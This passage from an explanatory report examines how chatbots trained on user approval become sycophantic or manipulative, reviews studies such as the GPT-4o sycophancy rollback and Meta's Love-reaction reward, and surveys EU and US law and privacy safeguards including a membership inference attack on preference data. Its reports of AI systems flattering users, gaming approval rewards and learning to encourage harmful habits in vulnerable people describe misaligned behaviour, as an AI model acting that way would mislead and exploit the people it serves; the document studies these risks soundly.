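The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

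The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, the account doesn't show how much of the problem came from these ratings. In some cases users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that they did so broadly.

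User approval also misled OpenAI when it reviewed the update. In a small trial before release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to release the update based on the users' response. A model that has learned to win users' approval will tend to pass a trial that counts thumbs-ups and preferences.

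OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to add more personalization, including a choice of personalities. That would give users more control, but some might choose a personality that flatters them.

### A reward for hearts

Meta has published a more controlled test on users of its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a "Love" reaction, which users left on about one reply in 1,000. They then trained three versions of a Llama model using scores for helpfulness and safety. One version gave the predicted Love reactions no weight, another gave them a small weight, and the third gave them a larger one. The researchers randomly assigned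 users to a version.

The small weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and the larger one raised it by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and by 16% with the larger one. The model also began to say goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. In one example, the reward model preferred a reply that answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

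This shows the incentive affecting real people, and the result was silly rather than sinister. However, Love reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where users are probably easiest to exploit. The researchers measured reactions, not whether the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs or left them worse off.

### Does a profile make a chatbot more sycophantic?

OpenAI and Meta describe pooling ratings from many users. Other researchers have left the model unchanged and given it information about the user.

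Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. But the researchers had written each message to elicit agreement with that particular persona, so this is a stress test rather than an estimate for everyday use. The effect shrank to between 2 and 4 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

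The same researchers measured how much people prefer agreeable replies. In three datasets of human preferences, people chose the more agreeable reply more often, by a margin of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, often because the user was right. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own questions, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built from annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. The incentive to flatter therefore depends a lot on whose ratings a company collects and how it collects them.

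Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They gave 13 models a user profile, memories retrieved from past chats, or both. On average, this personal context lowered the models' scores for resisting sycophancy by 61.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 49.0 to 1.2 out of 100 with a profile alone.

Part of that drop comes from how the study defines sycophancy. The judge, another language model, marked a reply down for moving from a general answer toward the user's preferences, though on a matter of taste that may be what the user wants. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of replies reversed too, which shows that the models follow the profile but not that they are wrong to do so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' seven points are a better measure of the harm because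 they exclude warranted agreement.

The study's results on narrowing are harder to dismiss. For each open-ended request for advice, Wang and colleagues listed the options that would be useful to that person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of them without a profile and 34.2% with one, and the options that models left out varied with traits such as gender, age and health. Asking a model to consider first whether it needed the personal information helped only a little. When GPT-5.4 mini had both a profile and memories, this prompt raised the share of useful options it mentioned from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when it had neither.

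*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement, but finds no increase when GPT 5.1 has context about the user.

### What happens over days and weeks?

These tests measure what chatbots write. Two randomized trials followed the people reading it.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They directly adjusted the model's internal activity to make it friendlier and more personal for some participants and more formal for others. In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions about 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session.

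People with the friendly versions, however, became more attached. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and the gap grew over the month. Their interest in AI companionship also rose by about 6 points, but their emotional and social health did not measurably improve. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a friendly version instead of a formal one. The pattern is based on people's own ratings over the month and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

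A company that trained on first-session ratings would choose the friendly version and overestimate how much people would like it a month later. The trial doesn't show that training on approval creates a friendly chatbot, because the researchers set the friendliness themselves. But in PRISM-X, fine-tuning on people's choices did increase relationship-seeking.

Some participants' chatbots could also draw on their earlier conversations. These participants noticed, rating the AI's memory of them at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among the others. But the memory had no significant effect on how much they liked the AI or on their wellbeing. It made the AI seem more like a friend than a tool by 3 points, compared with 14 points for the friendly manner.

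*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial whose main question was the effect of personalization. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of their previous sessions, the second group's received a profile based on a long survey, and the third group's received neither.

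Most changes came with repeated use. Participants felt closer to their chatbot with each session (d = 0.19 per session) and found it more competent and useful. Neither kind of personalization significantly changed any of this. The study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the increase may come from participants getting used to the study.

Personalization did affect how people took advice and what they disclosed, though not always in the direction a manipulator would want:

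- After the first session, people with personalized chatbots were less inclined to follow the advice (d = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the survey). The survey group then caught up somewhat. The memory group's chatbot had no memories yet on the first day, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off.
- People whose chatbot had a memory disclosed personal information at a faster-growing rate. They averaged 3.34 disclosures, compared with 3.04 without personalization, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.052). They didn't report that their conversations were any more intimate.
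- In a task at the end, neither personalized group accepted more impossible suggestions from an AI. The memory group accepted slightly more plausible ones (d = 0.17).
- The survey group ended up more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalization (d = 0.29).

Several of these results come from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for multiple tests, so some may be due to chance. The finding on disclosure deserves the most attention, because a chatbot that gets people to reveal more also collects more information to personalize with. But five days is short. Both trials also personalized the chatbot through text in its instructions, and Akbulut and colleagues say that a personalized reward model could have different effects.

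### Is a personal reward worse than a shared one?

Williams and colleagues give the main reason to think manipulation can arise without anyone intending it. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When users judge its replies instead, it can learn tricks that work on one kind of person. The researchers expect models trained separately for each user to be worse still, but they didn't test this.

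Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit pleases 2 users in 100 and puts off the other 98. If the system can't tell users apart, encouragement gets bad ratings on average and training removes it. But if the system can read the conversation, it can learn to encourage the two when their messages show that they would welcome it, as in the therapy experiment. That experiment used shared feedback, so targeting doesn't require a personal reward. With a user vector, the system could also recognize the two from their past ratings, even when their current messages look like everyone else's.

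Current user vectors are probably too crude for this. In the 2026 re-run on PRISM, the best personalized reward model barely beat a shared one, and personalized models do badly on people with unusual tastes. A company with years of one person's ratings might do much better.

A personal reward could also protect some people. If most users like flattery, a model trained on a shared reward flatters everyone, including those who would rather be told when they are wrong. A model trained on personal rewards could learn not to flatter those who don't want it.

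The evidence can't settle which effect is larger. The GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment both went wrong with shared rewards. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found more sycophancy after fine-tuning, but they grouped the personalized and pooled models together when comparing them with models without that training. The benchmarks, which tested profiles and memories, suggest that information about a user makes flattery more likely. That is a reason to expect trouble from a personal reward, but the benchmarks didn't test rewards. A direct test would train two chatbots on the same ratings, one with user vectors and one without, and compare how each treats the few people who reward harmful replies.

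## What do laws and company policies forbid?

Suppose a company's chatbot uses a model of Ana's preferences, learned from her chats and ratings, which predicts that she will like sympathetic replies. The company uses the same model to choose which version of a travel insurance advertisement she sees, and later which version of a political party's paid messages. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a rule specifically about models that predict what a user will approve of, so whether these uses are legal depends on more general laws. EU law is much stricter about the political messages than about the insurance advertisement.

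### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2, 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, explain that a company breaks the main ban, Article 5(1)(a), only if four conditions hold together:

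- The company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort behavior materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

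The insurance advertisement clearly meets the first condition. It might meet the second, because the Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include using someone's personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages. But the Commission also accepts that personalizing advertisements based on preferences is not inherently manipulative, and *Recital 29* of the Act protects common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws. Whether personalization is manipulative depends largely on how open the company is about it. Ana doesn't know that a model of her tastes picked the wording, which counts against the company.

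The advertisement almost certainly fails the last two conditions. The Commission requires a substantial impact on behavior, not a minor influence, and an unneeded insurance policy is a small loss. If the company were instead steering someone with a gambling problem to an online casino, the harm could easily be significant, and the case would depend on whether the wording had impaired the person's decision.

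A company can break this ban without intending to manipulate anyone. The European Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because those techniques "game" human feedback, as the chatbots did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. One of its examples, a well-being chatbot that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous exercise, resembles the therapy chatbot in those simulations. A company has a defense if the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate measures to prevent harm, but it isn't clear how well those measures have to work. The two obvious ones, adding safety data and filtering out harmful conversations, were unreliable in the simulations.

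### Which weaknesses count?

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, again only if it materially distorts behavior and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban doesn't require proof that the AI impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, but the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

That leaves out most of what psychological targeting uses. High neuroticism is not a disability, and the European Commission says loneliness doesn't count as a social or economic situation because anyone may experience it. Heavy debt or temporary unemployment may count. Someone who exploits a lonely person could still break Article 5(1)(a), but only by using one of the techniques it covers.

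A third ban, on "social scoring", comes closer to covering the reuse of an approval model. It applies to AI that evaluates people over time by their behavior or inferred personality, if the score leads to unfavorable treatment in a context unrelated to where the data came from. Ana's user vector is arguably such an evaluation, and insurance sales have little to do with her chats. Showing her one wording instead of another is probably not unfavorable treatment, but charging her more because the model predicts she won't complain might be.

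Breaking any of these bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, added new bans to Article 5, including one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It kept the two thresholds in the manipulation ban, which *EU AI Act prohibited practices* describes as much narrower than its name suggests. The AI Act classifies AI meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, and a chatbot that delivers a party's messages would probably qualify. This classification brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, but the Omnibus postponed them for these systems until December 2027.

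### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Ordinary consumer law is a more promising tool against the insurance advertisement. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive sales practices, and it does not require significant harm. According to the European Commission, authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, not that it did. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts that decision. A true story about an uninsured traveler could break the law if it made a rare disaster look common.

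The directive is older than today's personalized advertising, and on November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace it. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists the commercial exploitation of consumers' vulnerabilities among the problems it is meant to address. A 2025 consultation gave the example of advertisements that exploit "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states", according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025).

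EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 12 of the proposal would ban advertising based on profiling in only two cases: when it uses sensitive data, and when the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. A broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities was the preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment, but the Commission left it out of the proposal. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, complains that advertisers could still sort adults by whether they are poor, shop compulsively or think of themselves as losers.

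Article 10 could matter more to Ana. It would forbid sellers from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A chatbot is an online interface, and the article does not require significant harm. The proposal also defines vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act does. Its definition includes a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgment, which might cover a recent bereavement but probably not an anxious temperament. DSA Observatory (2026) had recommended going further and treating any exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of a seller's professional duty.

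None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after entering into force. Consumer-law scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) question the draft's scope and coherence in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for a campaign group, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the draft leaves too much of the work to users.

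### Is a user vector personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what the company may do with Ana's data, whether or not the message harms her. It covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

A user vector stored with Ana's account is almost certainly personal data, even if nobody can say what its numbers mean. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a user vector is also an assessment of a person. Using the vector to predict Ana's choices is probably profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates things such as preferences or behavior. The European Commission describes a 2023 case in which the Court treated a German credit score as profiling because it gave the probability that someone would repay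 a loan. A personalized reward model similarly gives the probability that someone will prefer a reply.

The answer is less certain if the company removes Ana's name and gives the vector to an advertiser. In 2025 the Court held that data without names can be personal for the company that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A vector of 100 numbers is probably unique to one person, but the advertiser can't identify Ana from it without fitting a second vector from her behavior elsewhere and matching the two.

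The GDPR may also change soon, through a part of the Digital Omnibus package that is still under negotiation. The Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the current definition and add standards for data with the names removed, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They also backed changes on AI that the campaign group noyb says in *AI* (2026) would create "massive loopholes".

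### Reusing chat data for advertising

If the vector is personal data, the company can't simply move it from the chatbot to the advertising department. The GDPR's purpose limitation principle requires any new use to be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the data. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person. Ana rated replies to get better ones, often in private conversations, so using the vector to sell her insurance looks incompatible.

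The company can avoid much of this problem by naming advertising as a purpose from the start, but it still needs a legal basis. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that Meta needed consent for personalized advertising that drew extensively on data from outside its own services. A company that uses only its own chats might argue that its case differs. Meta excluded the EU when it began using AI chats for advertising in December 2025, probably because of these rules.

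Consent is a weak protection. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, points out that many people click "I agree" to anything a website shows them. He therefore puts more weight on rules that protect people even after they have agreed. The right to object to direct marketing is one such rule, because it is absolute. If Ana objects, the company must stop using her vector to sell to her, but it may still use the vector to choose the replies she gets.

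These rules limit which data a company uses, but not how a message influences the reader. Zard argues that academic debate about behavioral advertising has focused on privacy and discrimination and largely overlooked manipulation, which he considers the most severe concern. If Ana gives valid consent, the GDPR does little to stop the insurance company from frightening her.

### Can an unnamed number be sensitive?

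The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal certain facts about a person, including health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Companies may use such data only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. Personality is not on the GDPR's list, so a neuroticism score does not automatically get this protection, although a diagnosis of an anxiety disorder does.

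One of the numbers in a user vector may be correlated with health, even if none is labeled "health". Suppose 100 of 1,000 users have depression, and the 100 users who score highest on one number include 30 of them. If the company sends a message only to those 100 high scorers, someone with depression is almost four times as likely to get it as someone without (30% compared with 7.8%). Yet 70 of the 100 recipients don't have depression, and perhaps nobody at the company knows about the correlation.

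Court rulings suggest that ignorance is not a complete defense. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal sexual orientation, and so counted as processing sensitive data. In its 2023 ruling on Meta, it said that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. But a partner's name makes the inference nearly certain, while an inference from the number in the example is usually wrong about the individual. If every weak correlation counted, almost all behavioral data would be sensitive. No court seems to have decided how strong a correlation must be for a learned vector to count as sensitive data. The company's legal position would be much worse if it had tested the number against health data and kept using it.

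The same uncertainty affects the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It bans advertisements based on profiling if the profiling uses sensitive data or if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. A chatbot that answers each user privately may not count as an online platform, because it doesn't distribute users' content to the public. The bans may also not cover a company that promotes its own products, because the Act defines an advertisement as something a platform shows in return for payment. Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend both bans to sellers in general.

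### Political messages

The party's messages face the strictest rules. An EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, lets advertisers target people online only with data collected from those people and with their explicit consent. The European Commission explains that the regulation also bans using sensitive data to profile people for political ads, and bans targeting people who are at least a year below voting age.

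A model that predicts which campaign messages Ana will like has in effect learned something about her political opinions, which are sensitive data. The ban on profiling with such data applies even if she consents. A model that used only her preference for sympathetic wording might be legal if she separately consented to political advertising, but the company would have to show that this preference didn't reveal her politics. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU when the regulation took effect.

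The regulation covers messages from political actors and messages designed to influence a vote. If a chatbot gradually comes to agree with each user's politics because users reward agreement, its messages have no sponsor and aren't designed to influence a vote. They could therefore fall outside the regulation even if they shifted more opinions than a paid campaign.

### How would anyone prove harm?

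The AI Act's manipulation ban applies to tailored messages only if they materially distort behavior. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average gain from personal information was less than half a point, which is too small to count as material distortion unless the average includes large effects on a few people.

According to the European Commission, authorities normally consider the average member of the targeted group, but they may consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalized. They can act before any harm happens, but they need a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm. The best evidence would be a comparison with a control group, which usually only the company can run.

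Small harms to many people are another difficulty. If tailored advertisements lead a million people to waste €5 each, the total loss is €5 million, but nobody has suffered much. The Commission considers the number of victims when judging whether harm is significant, but also says that the individual effects must always be material and significant. On that reading, the total loss would not be enough. Consumer law could still apply, because it requires only a likely effect on decisions.

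Regulators also lack information. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act has so far failed to increase transparency about how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from harming users.

### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 5 or the GDPR. The main federal tool is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive commercial practices. If the company had promised Ana never to use her chats for advertising, breaking that promise would be deceptive. The Cambridge Analytica case also involved deception. Changing the promise later doesn't necessarily make the use legal. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Gateway Learning, an education company, for applying a new privacy policy to data collected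 under the old one.

Without a broken promise, the agency would have to show unfairness, which means a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. American law is broader than the AI Act in one way, because the agency has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Ana could also argue that she couldn't avoid an influence she didn't know about. But the agency would still have to prove the injury, and a slightly more appealing advertisement for a useful product may not cause one.

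Many states have privacy laws that let people opt out of targeted advertising. These laws typically define it as advertising based on activity across different companies' websites and apps, which excludes ads that a chatbot company shows on its own service based on its own chats. Many of these laws also let people opt out of profiling, but only when it is used for major decisions, such as those about loans or housing. Maryland limits sensitive data more tightly, allowing companies to use it only when strictly necessary to provide what the person asked for.

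A few state laws on chatbots come closer. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots forbids companies from using what someone types to choose or customize the advertisements that person sees, except advertisements for the chatbot itself. If Ana's chatbot were a mental health service, the law would ban her insurance advertisement without anyone having to prove harm or decide whether a vector is sensitive. Texas bans AI systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime, but the ban doesn't cover ordinary sales or campaigning.

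Federal law generally doesn't stop a party from matching its messages to voters' personalities, and the constitutional protection of political speech would make a ban hard to pass. So in most states the company could probably use its own chat data to choose both kinds of message for an adult, as long as it didn't lie about doing so.

### What do companies forbid?

AI companies' own rules are in some ways stricter than American law. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban using its services for manipulating or deceiving people, exploiting their vulnerabilities, political campaigning, or lobbying, whether or not this causes significant harm. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 allows more political content but bans deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. Under either policy, a political party couldn't use the company's model to write a different appeal for each voter.

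The companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a new model is too dangerous to release without extra protection, are aimed at much larger harms. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale.

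OpenAI's original 2023 framework listed persuasion among four risks to track, but the company removed persuasion in April 2025. The revised framework concentrates on severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its usage policies, its rules for how models should behave, and investigations of misuse. This change is defensible because the measured effects of personalization are far below that threshold, but it means that a model's growing persuasiveness would not by itself trigger the framework's safeguards.

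Neither framework fits Ana's case well. They assess what a new model can do, but the company in her case is using an existing model and putting the data it holds about her to a new use. The usage policies don't help much either, because they mainly bind customers. The limits on the company itself are the law and its own promises about advertising, and it can rewrite those promises for data it hasn't collected yet.

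## Which safeguards limit reuse?

A company can change its promises, so a safeguard is most useful if it removes something the company would need to reuse Ana's data.

### Keeping preference data away from advertising

The simplest safeguard is an access rule that stops the advertising department from reading Ana's user vector. It doesn't affect the replies she gets, but it costs the company some revenue, so the company might later drop it. A second rule should keep advertising data, such as clicks and purchases, out of chatbot training. Such data would help a manipulator more than a model of approval would, so this rule probably prevents more manipulation than hiding a few style weights. Neither rule helps much if the advertising system can read the chats themselves, as the policies of OpenAI and Meta allow.

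The company could also store the vector only on Ana's phone. With a model like LoRe, the server would send several candidate replies with their scores for warmth and directness, and the phone would apply Ana's weights and show her the best one. The company would have to pay to generate replies that nobody reads. The method would also reveal information about Ana's preferences, because the phone has to report which reply she saw for the server to continue the conversation. The company could fit a new vector to those selections, and PReF needed only 15 well-chosen comparisons to learn a useful one.

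Expiry dates have a similar weakness. If the system deletes Ana's vector every three months, she has to spend a few minutes teaching it again, but a company that still has her chats and ratings can recompute the vector without her. Deletion has to cover those raw records too. Even then, a copy that has already reached an advertiser would stay useful for a long time, since most returning PRISM participants said their old preferences still fit. The shared parts of the model also keep whatever they learned from Ana, and Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how people could enforce a right to be forgotten against such a model.

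### What a trained model gives away

Someone without access to the records may still learn about them from the trained model. In a membership inference attack, a person who already has a piece of text tests whether it was in the training data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack for preference data. The attacker takes a question and two replies, and compares how likely the trained model and an earlier version are to write each reply. If training raised the probability of the preferred reply far more than that of the other, the example was probably in the data.

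The researchers scored the attack by how often it ranks a training example above an unused one, so guessing gets 0.5. On questions and answers from Stack Exchange, it scored 0.93 against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO and 0.52 against the same model trained with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. On film reviews, an easier task, it scored 0.56 against the DPO version and 0.51 against the reinforcement learning version.

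DPO leaks more because it adjusts the chatbot directly on the replies that people compared. P-DPO, the personalized method that real PRISM participants tried, is a form of DPO. Switching to reinforcement learning doesn't seem to reduce quality much, since the Mistral model trained that way also received a higher average reward. But Feng and colleagues attacked the finished chatbots, not the reward model. The reward model learns directly from people's choices and may leak more. Their attack also needs the model's exact probabilities and a suitable earlier version, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial chatbot.

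### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on such leaks. Developers add random noise during training so that no single contribution can change the result much. The user-level version, which Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply to preferences, covers everything one person contributed. Let M be the training process, D the full dataset and D′ the same dataset with one person's data changed. For any set O of possible trained models:

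Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana chose sympathetic replies rather than blunt ones, and then examines the trained model. Ignoring δ, what they find can multiply the odds by at most e^ε:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
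| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker would usually learn less.

Protecting a whole person is much harder than protecting one choice. The classic method flips some of the recorded choices at random. To protect a single choice with ε = 3, it can leave that choice correct 95% of the time. To give the same protection to someone who made 50 choices, it has to divide ε among them, which leaves each choice correct only 51.5% of the time and makes the data almost pure noise.

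Zhang and colleagues' method, AUP-RLHF, averages the training signal from each person's choices, tends to drop people whose average is far from everyone else's, and adds noise to the rest. They tested it by training a small Gemma model to summarize Reddit posts, using 50 choices from each of 1,800 users. With ε = 8, GPT-4 preferred the new summaries to those the model wrote before preference training in 63% of cases. With ε = 3, the figure was 39%, so by this measure the training made the summaries worse.

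The version that worked therefore had a privacy guarantee so weak that it allows near certainty about a person. Dropping outliers may also remove the preferences of people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalization. AUP-RLHF protects only the choices and treats the questions and replies as public. That makes sense for paid annotators but not for Ana, whose questions may be the most private part of her data.

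The method in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) protects the questions and replies as well. It adds noise only while training the reward model, then uses the model's scores to choose the best of several replies. Trained on 32,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, the reward model picked the preferred reply in 58.9% of new pairs with ε = 0.5 and 59.7% with ε = 2. Two methods that added noise to the chatbot's training reached 52% to 53%.

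The privacy guarantee covers each comparison separately. For someone who contributed 50 comparisons, an ε of 0.5 per comparison can add up to 25, which is too high to protect them in practice.

Cho and Sun also rely on a general rule that anything computed from a private model keeps its privacy guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the original data. The rule would still hold if the company used the scores to choose advertisements. Differential privacy protects Ana from people who examine the model, but it doesn't restrict how the model is used or stop a company that still has her chats from using them.

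### What a personal model has to remember

Differential privacy also conflicts with personalization. If changing all of Ana's data barely changes the system, the system can't treat her very differently from other users. Suppose half of all users like sympathetic replies and half like blunt ones, and the system must infer from Ana's choices which kind she likes. With user-level privacy at ε = 1, it can be right at most 73% of the time, for the same reason as in the table. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%.

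A developer can avoid part of this conflict by adding noise only to the parts of the model that all users share, such as LoRe's map from replies to component scores, and leaving each person's weights exact. Ana's choices then have little effect on anything other people can observe, and her weights still fit her. However, those weights reveal as much about her as before to anyone who obtains them.

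### Restricting personalization to style

Even when a system must remember something, developers can choose what it remembers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a chatbot should be free to adapt its tone, length, format and level of expertise, because these mainly affect the user. It recommends safeguards such as transparency and user control for value-laden subjects and vulnerable users, and says that facts and safety information should stay the same for everyone.

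Such a rule would prevent some well-documented harm. Chatbots with user profiles endorsed more false claims and left out useful advice more often, and both are changes of content. The rule would also inconvenience people with good reasons to want different content, such as a vegetarian who would have to mention their diet in every request for a recipe.

The rule would not stop psychological targeting. The phone advertisements for extraverts and worriers differed in tone and emphasis, which the rule allows. Xu and colleagues found that matching had more consistent effects when only the presentation varied. Gârbacea accepts that preferences about communication style can reveal health, political views and sexual orientation.

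A developer could try to remove such information from the vectors. It would give some users a personality questionnaire, find the numbers that best predict neuroticism, and adjust them until they no longer predict it. Suppose the best predictor is the warmth weight, and the developer sets it to 0.65 for everyone, halfway between Ana's 1.0 and Ben's 0.3. The predicted chance that Ana prefers the sympathetic reply falls from 77% to 62%. Her directness weight (0.4, compared with Ben's 0.9) may still reveal her neuroticism. This method also requires the developer to collect personality scores, which it could instead use to train a model that predicts traits from the chats.

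### Limiting how hard the system pursues approval

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged but limits how much it can affect the replies. With best-of-n selection, no reply can become more than n times as likely as it was in the original language model. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Cho and Sun show that if all rewards lie between −B and B, training that reaches its optimum makes no reply more than e^(2ηB) times as likely as before, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. With ηB = 0.5, the limit is a factor of about 2.7.

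Cutting n from 12 to 4 lowers the best-of-n limit by two thirds. It also reduces the expected gain in score by a little over a third, since m, the expected maximum of n draws, falls from 1.63 to 1.03. That loss is worth accepting to prevent a rare fault, such as a threat the model would write once in 10,000 replies, but the cut does little to reduce common faults. In the earlier example of sycophancy, choosing the best of 12 replies doubled the rate of agreement with a false belief from 20% to 40%. Choosing the best of 4 would still raise it to 37.5%.

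Developers could also have the system ask Ana a week later whether she was glad of the advice, and train it on that answer instead of her first reaction. In the month-long British trial, the friendly chatbots lost most of their lead in engagement ratings, so training on later ratings would reward friendliness much less.

By then, however, participants had grown more attached to the friendly versions, and a person persuaded by a chatbot may sincerely approve of the result. Gârbacea warns of "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve people's preferences while gradually shifting them to suit its own objectives. Later ratings would also be scarce and hard to trace to a particular reply.

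### Who sets the bounds?

In the 2023 framework by Kirk and colleagues, three parties share the decisions:

- **Tier One:** The provider of the language model must block output that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence.
- **Tier Two:** That provider, or a company building an application on the model, can add its own restrictions and requirements. It might require several viewpoints on contentious topics.
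- **Tier Three:** Users choose what they like within those bounds.

A lower tier can't override a higher one. This protects the public from a user who wants a racist chatbot, but it gives Ana little protection from the company, which ranks above her. If she asks never to see insurance offers and the company requires them at Tier Two, the company's requirement applies. The tiers also govern only what a chatbot writes, not what else the company does with its scores, and the insurance message would be acceptable at every tier.

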